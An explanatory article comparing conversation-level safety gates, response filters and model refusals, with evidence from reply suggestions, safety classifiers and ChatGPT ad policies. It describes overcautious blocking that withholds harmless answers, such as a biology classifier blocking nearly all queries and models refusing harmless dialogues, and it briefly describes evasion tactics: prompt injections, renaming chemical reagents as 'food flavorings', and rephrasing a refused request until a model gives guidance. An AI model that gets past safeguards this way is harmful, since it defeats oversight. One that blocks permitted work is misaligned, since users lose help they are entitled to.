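# Withholding AI output because of the conversation: context-level safety filtering and how it differs from refusing a response

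## What it means to withhold output because of the conversation

Context-level suppression means showing a user no output, or something other than the usual output, because of the conversation in which the output would appear. The decision does not depend on the content of any particular response. The drawback is that a system that scans conversations for danger will sometimes cut off harmless ones.

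Smart Reply, a feature of Google's ML Kit, is a simple working example. ML Kit is a set of ready-made machine-learning functions for phone apps. An app sends Smart Reply the recent messages of a chat and gets back short answers that the user can send with a tap. According to Google's documentation page, *Smart Reply*, the model uses at most the ten latest messages. It first detects the language and stops if it isn't English. It then compares the messages with a list of sensitive topics and suggests nothing if it finds a match. Otherwise, it suggests up to three replies, depending on how many candidates meet a confidence threshold.

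Google's *智能回复*, the Chinese edition of its Smart Reply documentation, includes an example in which one person asks "are you on your way?", a friend answers "Running late, sorry!", and the feature suggests "No worries", a sad face and "No problem!". If the friend had instead reported a death in the family, the sad face might be acceptable, but the other two replies would be appalling. A filter for offensive language would still allow "No problem!", because the text is inoffensive by itself and is wrong only as a reply to that message. When Google released the feature, 9to5Google (2019) reported that it would make no suggestions in response to profanity or in cases of personal tragedy or hardship.

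The app receives little information about why the suggestions are missing. Google's *Generate smart replies with ML Kit on Android* lists three possible reasons for an empty result: the model lacks confidence in its candidates, the conversation is not in English, or the subject matter is sensitive. An unsupported language has its own status code. Google's list of codes for an earlier, now deprecated version of the interface covered only success, an unsupported language and the lack of an applicable reply, with no code for a sensitive topic.

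### Gate, response filter and refusal

Let *c* stand for the conversation, meaning everything the product can read at the moment when output would appear, and let *r* stand for a candidate response. A gate is a function of the conversation alone:

*g*(*c*) = show or withhold

A typical gate computes a risk score from *c* and withholds output when the score passes a threshold. A gate "fires" when it withholds output. Smart Reply's sensitive-topic check is a gate. Its language check is also a gate, strictly speaking, although it is meant to prevent incompetent replies, not harmful ones.

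A response filter takes two arguments:

*f*(*c*, *r*) = keep or remove

A response-level filter judges candidates one at a time, so it can keep one and remove another within the same conversation. Smart Reply also does this with a confidence test that determines whether the user sees three suggestions or fewer, but that test checks relevance, and a separate gate handles safety.

A refusal is a value of *r*. The model receives the conversation and writes a reply declining the request. Because a refusal is text, it can vary in degree. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive language model safeguards, sorts responses into categories that include flat refusal, refusal with reasons, and "partial compliance", which is deliberately vague without disclosing that anything was left out.

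All three fit on one line:

conversation → gate → model (which may refuse) → response filter → user

Only the gate can act before the model has generated anything. A response filter needs at least the beginning of a response to judge, and a refusal is itself generated output, which a filter could in principle remove. A gate is defined by its input, which is the conversation alone, so a product may run it while the model is already writing, to save time, and discard the draft if the gate fires. Formally, a gate is a response filter that ignores *r*. It therefore withholds output in the same conversations whatever the model would have written, even if the model were flawless.

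Software that calls Google's Gemini models through Google Cloud can tell filtering from a refusal by the result it receives. According to Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses*, if a filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the model, the result contains feedback about the prompt and no candidate response. If a filter blocks a response the model has already generated, the result contains a candidate with no content and a code for why generation stopped. A refusal would show neither pattern, because the software receives it like any other finished answer. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behavior and gives the model no feedback when a response is blocked. A refusal is part of the model's behavior, so a developer who wants fewer or gentler refusals has to change the model or its instructions.

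The same classifier can check both a model's input and its output. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a component called Guard that independently checks every incoming request and every outgoing response. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses a version of Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, that can act as a gate on the user's input or a filter on the model's response. It labels either one safe, unsafe or controversial, and for responses it also labels whether the model refused. Another version reads a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it, so it can stop a response early, but only after it has begun. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), this version flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, to avoid false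 alarms.

A gate can check much more of a conversation than the latest message. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to two of its Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, so content that users never typed can trigger one, as *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns. Some blocks come before the model has produced any output and others interrupt it partway through, so what users experience as a single safeguard can combine gating with response filtering. Anthropic's billing rules use the word "refusals" for blocks that come before any output, although a classifier, rather than the model, blocked the request.

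### Three kinds of product

How much missing output matters depends on what the output was for. *A Dataset and Baselines for Multilingual Reply Suggestion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reply suggestion systems, which help a user answer someone else's message quickly, from chatbots, which aim to keep a conversation going. A suggestion system can offer nothing, and users have little reason to notice because they can still type their own reply. At least in email, they are also used to seeing no suggestions. Google's Inbox by Gmail offered them on only about 11% of messages, according to *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016).

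Other products show something alongside an answer. For example, OpenAI shows ads below some ChatGPT responses but keeps them away from sensitive topics such as personal health and politics, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. In this case, the candidate response *r* is the ad, and the conversation *c* already includes the assistant's answer. If a gate withholds the ad, the answer remains. Users did not ask for the ad, and few will wonder why it is missing.

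People use a chat assistant for its output, and a blank space under a question looks like a fault or a rebuff, so the product nearly always has to show something in place of a withheld answer. This substitute is called the fallback. It may be a fixed message, a referral to help or, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an answer from a less capable model with a notice that the switch has happened. Losing an answer can also matter more than losing a suggested reply. Without a suggested "No worries", a user spends another second or two typing, whereas a user who doesn't get an answer about a medicine may not get what they opened the app for.

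### Two errors and the rates that describe them

Calling a conversation "unsafe" means only that the product's usual output would be unacceptable there. For example, a chat about a funeral is unsafe for cheerful reply suggestions but safe for a spelling checker.

A gate can miss an unsafe conversation and let through output that should have been withheld. It can also fire in a conversation where the output would have been acceptable, which is a false suppression. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction, but by whether the content is in scope. A false negative occurs when the classifier misses in-scope content, and a false positive when it fires on out-of-scope content. The two ways of counting errors can give different results, because a policy may put a whole topic in scope, including many conversations in which the model would have answered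 harmlessly. A gate that follows such a policy exactly makes no errors by the policy's standard but still produces false suppressions.

Suppose a product handles 1,000 conversations, 20 of them are unsafe, and the model always produces an output to show when the gate allows it.

| | Gate fires, output withheld | Gate does not fire, output shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations | 16 | 4 | 20 |
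| Harmless conversations | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are actually unsafe, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of unsafe conversations in which the gate fires. It fires in 16 of the 20, or 80%, and misses the other 4. The display rate is the share of all conversations in which the product shows output, here 935 in 1,000, or 93.5%.

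The gate wrongly suppressed output in 49 of the harmless conversations, or 5% of them, so someone having a harmless conversation had a 5% chance of being stopped. These false suppressions also made up 75% of the 65 times the gate fired, so most of the people it stopped had done nothing to warrant it.

Display rate and coverage are easy to confuse because showing less output looks more careful. A gate that ignored the conversations and withheld output in 65 of the 1,000 at random would have the same display rate of 93.5%, but on average it would catch only 1.3 of the 20 unsafe ones, a coverage of 6.5%. A company can measure display rate by counting how often output appears, but to measure coverage or false suppression, someone has to decide which conversations were unsafe.

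Sensitive conversations that the filter misses are also easier to notice than suggestions it wrongly withholds. Google asks developers who encounter inappropriate Smart Reply suggestions to report them, and uses the reports to improve the sensitive-topic filter. These reports can reveal missed conversations, but not wrongly withheld suggestions, because nobody saw those.

### A word with two opposite meanings

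"Trigger" means to show output in work on reply suggestion, but to block it in recent writing on chat assistants. Kannan and colleagues compute a score for each incoming email, and when the score passes a threshold, the system "triggers" and looks for replies. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes the same arrangement and calls the component a triggering model. Gmail's 11% trigger rate meant that 89% of messages got no suggestions. When Anthropic announced at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, it meant that more than 95% of sessions went ahead with no fallback.

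The scores also have opposite effects. A high score from Gmail's model is an estimate that the user is likely to reply, and it allows output, while a high risk score from a gate blocks it. Kannan and colleagues remark that slight over-triggering may be worthwhile because an unused suggestion does little harm. They are recommending that the system show more suggestions, but in Anthropic's sense of "trigger", the same advice would mean withholding more output.

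## When to withhold by context and when to judge each response

A context-level gate withholds output based on the conversation, regardless of what the model would have written. This makes sense if almost anything the product could show in that conversation would be wrong, or if nothing can check the output before the user sees it. But if some outputs would be fine and others harmful, a gate blocks the fine ones too, and a filter that evaluates the response together with the conversation can do better. Which situation applies depends on the product as much as on the topic.

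### Replies that are harmless only by themselves

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "context-sensitive unsafety" for replies that are safe when read alone but become unsafe because of the message before them. For example, "I think so" is harmless by itself but unsafe as a reply to a message claiming that everyone of a certain race is violent. Insults don't fit the definition because they are unsafe in any context.

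Sun and colleagues' taxonomy lists six ways a chatbot can fail like this. The chatbot can harm the user by answering rudeness with sarcasm, ignoring a risk to the user's health, or giving medical advice it isn't qualified to give. It can harm other people by agreeing with a toxic statement, expressing bias against a group, or taking sides on a sensitive topic such as a politician. Sun and colleagues collected no data on sensitive topics because views of what is sensitive differ so much between regions, cultures and individuals.

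For the other five categories, they built DiaSafety, a set of 11,492 pairs of a message and a reply, of which 5,181 are unsafe. The pairs came from Reddit, existing collections of medical and mental-health conversations, and two chatbots of the time, DialoGPT and Blenderbot. The researchers first discarded replies that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored as toxic. Crowdworkers then read the remaining replies without the messages and removed any that were offensive on their own. For three categories, three workers judged each reply again alongside its message, and the majority decided the label. For medical advice and toxic agreement, trained classifiers supplied the labels, with about 92% accuracy in spot checks. People often disagreed about the hard cases. Agreement on whether a reply ignored a health risk was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

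The team then tried existing safety tools on the data, including Perspective API, a popular toxicity checker, and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) classifier, which other researchers had built to assess replies in context.

| Tool and what it read | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, reply alone | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Perspective API, message and reply | 62.3% | 45.1% |
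| BAD classifier, message and reply | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| BAD classifier plus a medical-topic classifier | 75.3% | 49.4% |
| Classifier trained on DiaSafety, message and reply | 85.8% | 14.1% |

The 6.3% is partly a result of the team having already removed the replies that a similar tool would catch. In the next row, where the message was included, Perspective API caught ten times as many unsafe replies but also flagged almost half of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic language in some of the messages, so the tool was partly scoring the message and would have flagged a good reply as well. Similarly, the medical-topic classifier detected medical subjects rather than bad advice, so it flagged replies such as "maybe you should see a doctor".

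DiaSafety is therefore good evidence that a filter should read the conversation, but weak evidence for a gate. It contains 6,311 acceptable replies, many of them to hostile or distressing messages. It also contains failures that no gate could prevent. In one example, a user mentions an upcoming flight over Cape Verde, which would not trigger a gate, and the chatbot bets that the people there are lazy. Justifying a gate requires showing that hardly any reply the product could offer would be acceptable.

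### Conversations in which no suggestion is welcome

The closest thing to such evidence comes from email. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can’t Reply with That*, interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about automatic reply suggestions. One called answering emails about a tragedy, an illness or a person's feelings "a very tricky and hard task". Another worried that the system would suggest "that's great news" in reply to an email about a death. A third had used a messaging app whose suggestions were "sad for a happy thing, but happy for a sad thing".

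Robertson and colleagues distinguish two harms. A suggestion can offend the user who sees it, and it can damage a relationship if the user sends it. The first harm can occur even if the user never taps the suggestion, so the user's freedom to ignore a bad suggestion does not fully excuse it.

Some interviewees disliked automatic replies whatever the wording. One objected to messages that sound "very canned" because they suggest that the sender was in a hurry and didn't take the time to add a personal note. If a condolence matters because someone took the trouble to write it, then even a well-phrased "I'm so sorry for your loss" is a poor suggestion. A response filter wouldn't block it, because the wording is fine. This is probably the best argument for a gate on reply suggestions, although it applies a remark about email in general to a case the interviewee didn't mention.

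The same team ran controlled experiments with 132 short scenarios, each an email with a reply. The scenarios covered seven kinds of problem, including replies that were impolite, confusing, overly positive or "dissonant", meaning they struck the wrong emotional note. Most of the replies (84%) came from suggestions that a major email provider was using in April 2019, some with slight edits. Each scenario had 12 versions, covering six senders, from a sibling to a supervisor, with and without a greeting and sign-off. The 259 crowdworkers gave 9,504 assessments. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient each reply was, said whether they would send it as it stood, and suggested improvements.

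Workers rated dissonant replies as the least appropriate, below even the impolite ones. They would have sent 39.6% of the replies unchanged when the sender was a parent and 35.6% when the sender was a supervisor. The greeting and sign-off made almost no difference.

These results support care with emotional messages, but they don't show that withholding suggestions is better. Nobody rated an email with no suggestions, so the experiments only compare bad suggestions with each other. The workers' corrections are also some evidence against a gate. When they lengthened or shortened a dissonant reply, the change averaged 4.4 words, and a typical fix was to add "sorry". If such small changes can repair a reply, a better model might have suggested an acceptable one. In one published example of dissonance, the email reports a clean bill of health from the doctor, and the reply is "That's too bad."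 A gate triggered only by tragedy would have let that reply through, while one triggered by any mention of health would also have blocked "Great news!".

### The case for judging the response

A gate's mistakes come largely from treating a worrying message as if it had already produced a bad answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven openly available language models. 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source dataset, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the models. A gate that followed the labels would mostly have blocked prompts that drew no harmful reply.

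Those figures exaggerate the gap, because the label had two meanings. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts came from a collection of plainly harmful requests. The others were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and often fail. A fairer comparison is between classifiers that Mishra and colleagues trained on replies labeled for actual harm. When four of their five classifiers saw only the prompt, 46% to 49% of the interactions they flagged were harmful. When they also saw the reply, that rose to between 58% and 64%, and they caught more of the harmful replies. Even this comparison somewhat favors judging the response, since all the classifiers saw replies during training.

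The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so with only one model and 18 with all seven. Sun and colleagues found similar variation in 2021. The smallest DialoGPT gave an unsafe reply to 45.1% of messages testing whether it would ignore health risks, compared with 7.2% for the largest Blenderbot. A context-level filter that suits a weak model will therefore withhold more and more acceptable answers as models improve, unless someone keeps loosening the filter.

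OpenAI has made the broadest argument for judging the output rather than the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company had trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to answer in full or refuse. They call this approach brittle and illustrate it with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Because a yes-or-no decision on the prompt depends on a guess about intent, a small change of wording can turn a full answer into a refusal. Neither result suits dual-use questions, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack, because a full answer may give an attacker too much and a refusal leaves a student without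 any help.

The alternative, which they call safe-completion, trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about a written policy and then choose a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, it produces answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. In an invented example, a complete recipe for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a useful overview that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for a severe violation, and a curt refusal gets little reward even though it is safe. A minor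 violation loses only part of the reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the answers. GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a matched pair that differed only in the safety method. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers who compared the pair's answers without seeing OpenAI's policy found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time.

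Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. A gate can't make an unsafe answer less harmful, because it either withholds the answer or lets all of it through.

These experiments compared two ways of training a model to make its own decision, and none of them included a gate. The brittleness objection also applies to a gate, because a gate makes a yes-or-no decision on the input, but the measured gains may not apply. OpenAI also kept one rule that depends on context. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method for making refusals more constructive, likewise keeps the boundary between what a model answers and what it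 refuses.

### What a separate gate still offers

Safe-completion relies on the judgment of the same model whose mistakes are the problem. One argument for gates is that a separate component is easier to change and may still work when the model's judgment fails.

The first point is well supported. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The company estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. A separate classifier also leaves clearer records. Anthropic's API returns the same stop code for a classifier block and a refusal by the model, but an additional field identifies the classifier responsible, so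 a developer can tell which component to fix.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can follow a conversation on their own. *MTMCS-Bench* (January 2026), a test that uses dialogues about images, found that models often handled early harmless questions well but failed to adjust as the conversation escalated. Several refused an unsafe request, then gave detailed guidance when the user rephrased it as innocent-looking questions. A gate that reads the whole conversation could take the original request into account. But the models were also overcautious in harmless versions of the same dialogues, and a gate could easily make that worse.

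Newer models do use the conversation history. *DailySafe* (2026), a November test of everyday hazards, changed one earlier message in each of 60 conversations so that a risk either remained or disappeared. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 meters of clearance and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 meters high. When a model intervened in the dangerous version, it went ahead in the safe version between 69.6% and 82.8% of the time, depending on the model. With the danger present, Claude Opus 5.5 still went ahead in 3.3% of trials and GPT-6 Sol in 17.2%. Such rates may be tolerable for parking, but not for a subject in which one bad answer could contribute to many deaths. For those subjects, a second safeguard is worth having even if it is cruder than the model.

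### Reading the conversation and the response together

A product can check both the context and the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that Anthropic developed to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier first reads the prompt alone, as a context-level filter would. It then reads the response in small batches as the model writes it, interpreting each batch in light of the prompt.

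Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the input and another for the output. The output classifier could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question, for example when a user had told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". In that case, the user deliberately creates the "I think so" problem.

A single larger classifier that read both sides of the conversation used 50% more computing than the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by running a check that needs little computing on every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to a check that needs more. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces internally as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide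 whether to block.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | Live queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, makes a more dramatic comparison. It reports that the new system blocks 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38%, and adds about 1% to computing, down from 23.7%. The older figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations, whereas the new figure is a share of individual queries. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a pair of separate input and output classifiers, it blocked only 0.073%. Much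 of the fall from 0.38% therefore probably has little to do with reading both sides together, and the reduction in computing is the clearer gain.

The final system wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of all queries, and possibly fewer, because some of its blocks may have been correct. The rate is also low because few people ask about such weapons, and a gate for grief or illness would activate far more often. The version that needs the least compute is less independent of the model, since its probe reads one particular model's internal numbers and a new model would presumably need a new probe.

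A classifier that is given both the prompt and the reply may not use both. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their company's response filter on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each reply would achieve 25%, and a filter that ignored the replies would get no pairs right. The filter did badly because 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first word or part of a word, so it could score well by judging the prompt, and in effect it had mostly learned to do that. The developers fixed much of this by adding 106,043 training examples. About half were safe, and many of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. False positives fell by 38%.

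*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes CompanionGuard, a filter for companion chatbots whose training data includes a similar contrast. Most unsafe conversations appear twice in the data, once ending with the last acceptable reply and once with the first unacceptable one. Buyers and builders of a combined classifier can run a simple version of this check by replacing a bad reply with a good one and seeing whether the classification changes.

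### Five questions for choosing

The choice for a product depends on five questions, whose answers are quite different for an email suggestion, an ad and a chat reply.

| | Email reply suggestion | Ad below a chat answer | Chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the user notice silence? | Rarely | Almost never | Always |
| Could any output be acceptable? | Often, but perhaps not after a death | Hardly any, if the objection is to advertising at such a moment | Nearly always, even if it is only a referral |
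| Can the product check the output before the user sees it? | Yes | Yes | Only with a delay, or piece by piece |
| How bad is one miss? | Hurtful, and worse if sent | Hurtful, and bad for the company | Anything from trivial to catastrophic |
| Who loses from silence? | The user, by a few seconds | The company and the advertiser | The user, sometimes seriously |

If no output could be acceptable, a gate is the right tool, and the answers to the other questions matter much less. If some output could be acceptable, the product should judge each response when it can do so in time, and add a gate only for conversations in which letting an unacceptable response through would be much worse than showing nothing. The cost formula that sets the threshold determines how much worse it must be.

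An email product should therefore use a gate for a short list of subjects and a response filter everywhere else. Suppose a colleague writes that her father has died. The gate should withhold all suggestions, because current evidence doesn't establish that any would be welcome, even if each were checked first, and the user only has to type a sentence without them. If she writes instead that she has a dentist's appointment at three, "No problem!" is useful, and a gate that reacted to every medical word would remove it for no benefit. The response filter should also handle faults that don't depend on the subject. For example, when Robertson and colleagues wrote, Gmail was suppressing suggestions that contained gendered pronouns because the system might guess a person's gender wrongly.

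Ads are the clearest case for withholding by context. If a user has just asked what a cancer diagnosis means, an ad for running shoes is inoffensive by itself, and an ad for a treatment center is relevant and possibly worse. The objection is to selling anything at that moment, so checking each ad separately would miss it. The user loses little when a context filter withholds ads often, because they still get the answer. But the company that sets the filter's threshold loses revenue, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high and withhold too few ads.

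A chat answer needs the opposite default. A user who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could be a worried parent, a nurse or someone in distress, and nearly all of them are better served by some answer than by none. The model should shape its answer to the conversation, and a classifier should read the answer and the conversation together. This check is hard to time because chat products usually show text as the model writes it. The product can hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, which makes the user wait, or check as it goes and risk showing the beginning of something harmful. Mishra and colleagues found that their classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-text overall score using only the first 30% of a reply. Holding back only the opening may therefore be a reasonable compromise for ordinary subjects, although it would miss an answer that turns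 harmful near the end.

Withholding chat answers because of the conversation is easiest to justify for a narrow subject such as biological weapons, where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic and a determined user might persuade the model to give one. Even there, someone with an innocent question will sometimes not get an answer they need.

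## Deciding which conversations should get no output

Before building a detector, a team has to write down which conversations it should catch. "Sensitive conversations" is too vague, because two careful people would sort the same hundred chats differently and neither could show that the other was wrong. A usable rule specifies which output to withhold, why, and how to label difficult cases.

### Four grounds for withholding

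Providers withhold output for four reasons that have little in common.

One reason to withhold output is that the conversation is about a sensitive subject, such as a bereavement. The subject alone makes cheerful reply suggestions and ads unwelcome, even though nobody has done anything wrong and the person reading the message may be calm.

Harmful intent can be a reason to withhold output even when the subject, such as banking, is ordinary. Suppose a user asks for a text message that will trick an elderly neighbor into revealing her bank password. The reason to withhold it is what the user means to do with it, since a bank employee who trains staff to spot such messages might ask for nearly the same thing.

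A third ground is that the user is vulnerable. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants looked for harms in a free chatbot that sells ads based on what users confide. One of their examples was a user who discloses a gambling problem and then gets casino promotions. The conversation may have moved on to holidays by the time the ad appears, so the gate has to store a fact about the user that may have come up many messages earlier.

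Finally, a provider may withhold output on subjects it does not want to speak about. Elections are the most familiar example. A company may not want its assistant to recommend a candidate, or its advertisers' names to appear under an argument about abortion. This ground protects the provider's neutrality or reputation, so it can apply even when no user is at risk.

The November 20 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) roughly follows these differences in its wording. The entries on hacking and fraud cover "requests", so they depend on what the user wants done. Those on gambling and weapons cover "discussions", so the subject is enough for them to apply. An entry on personal vulnerability covers a real person's grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship, so someone has to decide whether the person is real. A labeller who overlooks these small differences in wording will mislabel many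 conversations.

### What goes wrong with a single list

Which of the four grounds apply depends on the kind of output being withheld. Suppose a chat assistant that carries ads handles 1,000 conversations. Of these, 30 concern a death, 50 concern a political dispute, 15 involve a user in a fragile state, and in 5 the user asks for help in harming someone, with no overlap. The provider wants no ads in any of these 100 conversations, but wants to withhold the answer only in the 5 with harmful intent. If a single list of forbidden topics controlled both outputs, the assistant would withhold 100 answers, and 95 of those would be false suppressions.

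The solution is a separate rule for each kind of output, with the reason for each entry written beside it. A better detector would not help, and shortening the list to restore the answers would also bring back ads under messages about funerals.

A list of excluded topics written for one purpose can be too broad for another. OpenAI's list for ads rules out ads in discussions about weapons, which is reasonable when the only loss is an ad. If a developer reused that entry to decide whether the assistant should answer at all, a student writing about medieval siege engines would get no answer.

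*CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an older chatbot that had a related problem. A University of Texas at Dallas team built it for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that hold open-ended social conversations. The chatbot moved in random order through topics such as movies, books, family, pets and travel. It had to filter certain categories of content, but the filter caught too many harmless remarks, so the team loosened it. Such remarks might include a description of a murder in a movie or a mention of a pet that died. A filter that suits a bank's help desk would often interrupt this sort of chat.

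Even a rule with a single purpose can be too broad. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) screened Reddit posts by asking GPT-4 whether each one contained sensitive topics such as mental health, trauma, personal loss or serious illness, "or other issues that require careful handling". The final phrase could cover almost anything, and the prompt doesn't distinguish a writer who is ill from one who is discussing a hospital drama. That may be tolerable in an experiment, where researchers can use another post, but a product that used the same prompt would withhold output from many people.

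### The promise about ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's policy on ads in ChatGPT is the best-documented public attempt to write such a rule. OpenAI announced the ads on January 16, 2026, and began testing them on February 9 with logged-in adults in the United States on its free and low-cost Go tiers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

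Critics quickly pointed out how much the promise left undefined. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Raffaele Ciriello, a lecturer in business information systems, objected that OpenAI had not explained what counted as sensitive, how broadly it would define health, or who would decide. He expected such commitments to weaken under commercial pressure, as he argued they had on social media. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questioned how ChatGPT could recognize a sensitive topic among the billions of highly personal questions people send it. US Senator Markey wrote to OpenAI asking how it would protect users from manipulation and exploitation.

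OpenAI published its first detailed ad policies in March and has revised them repeatedly. The main changes affected two rules, one about conversations and one about advertisers.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Rule affected |
|---|---|---|
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocks ads by default | Conversations |
| July | OpenAI clarifies which health and finance categories may advertise, and in which markets | Advertisers |
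| August | Licensed lawyers in the US may advertise | Advertisers |
| November | OpenAI adds detail to its existing rules | Both |

The April change matters most here because it ended the blanket ban on ads in conversations that sought medical advice. Afterwards, ads could appear in them unless the conversation was sensitive for some other reason. OpenAI now promises on its help page to keep ads away from "personal health", where it wrote "health" in the February announcement. It has updated that announcement three times, most recently on August 11, but has not changed the original sentence, so anyone who reads it today would expect more protection than the current rule gives.

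Ciriello was therefore right that OpenAI could easily reinterpret the promise, and the company did so after about two months. The narrower rule is still easier to defend, because a ban on health as a subject also covers someone choosing a yoga mat, who isn't harmed by seeing an ad. The newer wording applies to people in difficulty, so it moves health from the first ground, a sensitive subject, toward the ground of a vulnerable user.

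The November version also addresses part of the complaint about definitions. OpenAI now considers what the conversation is about, whether that subject is central, and whether anyone discloses a sensitive personal situation. Ads may still appear after a passing mention of a sensitive subject, and they may be blocked even when the subject is presented as education or fiction. Protected conversations include those about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, as well as those about grief, relationship distress, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT itself.

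The rules still leave some cases unclear. OpenAI calls its examples incomplete and decides the outcomes itself. On its help page, it promises to keep ads away from politics, while its detailed policy lists political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilization, along with contentious social issues. A neutral question about how to register to vote is political in the ordinary sense, but the detailed policy does not obviously cover it.

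### Which advertisers, and which conversations

An ad has to pass both the rule about advertisers, which determines who may buy ads and what they may promote, and the rule about conversations, which determines where any ad may appear. Readers can easily mistake news about one rule for news about the other.

In November, Pennic (2026) reported in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that WebMD Ignite was working with OpenAI to offer ChatGPT advertising to eligible US health systems. The arrangement affects only who can advertise, and OpenAI still bars a hospital's ad from a conversation about the user's own illness. The same ad could appear when someone asks which urgent care clinics open on Sundays.

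The conversation rule and the advertiser rule also fail in different cases. Ciriello worried that someone asking how to wind down after a stressful day might see ads for alcohol delivery. No conversation rule would reliably prevent that, because the question is harmless, but OpenAI's ban on alcohol ads should. The ban on gambling ads only partly protects the gambler from the workshop, because OpenAI may accept an ad for a casino resort that promotes the hotel and not the gambling. If the user has mentioned the gambling problem and then asks for ideas for a weekend away, such an ad could pass the advertiser rule. Only a conversation rule that takes the earlier disclosure into account would stop it.

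Approving health advertisers also makes the conversation rule harder to apply. OpenAI chooses ads partly by matching them to the topic of the conversation, so a hospital's ad will tend to match conversations similar to those where it is forbidden. The detector will have to make most of its decisions about borderline conversations, where labellers disagree most.

A third question is whether a conversation may influence ads shown elsewhere. Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI tools to target ads on its social media platforms, except for conversations about topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how Meta will handle those topics. OpenAI faced the same objection. ChatGPT can also use past chats to personalize ads when a user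 has that setting switched on. A rule that only keeps ads out of a conversation about debt leaves open whether that conversation may influence later ads, so the rule should cover those too.

### What outsiders have measured

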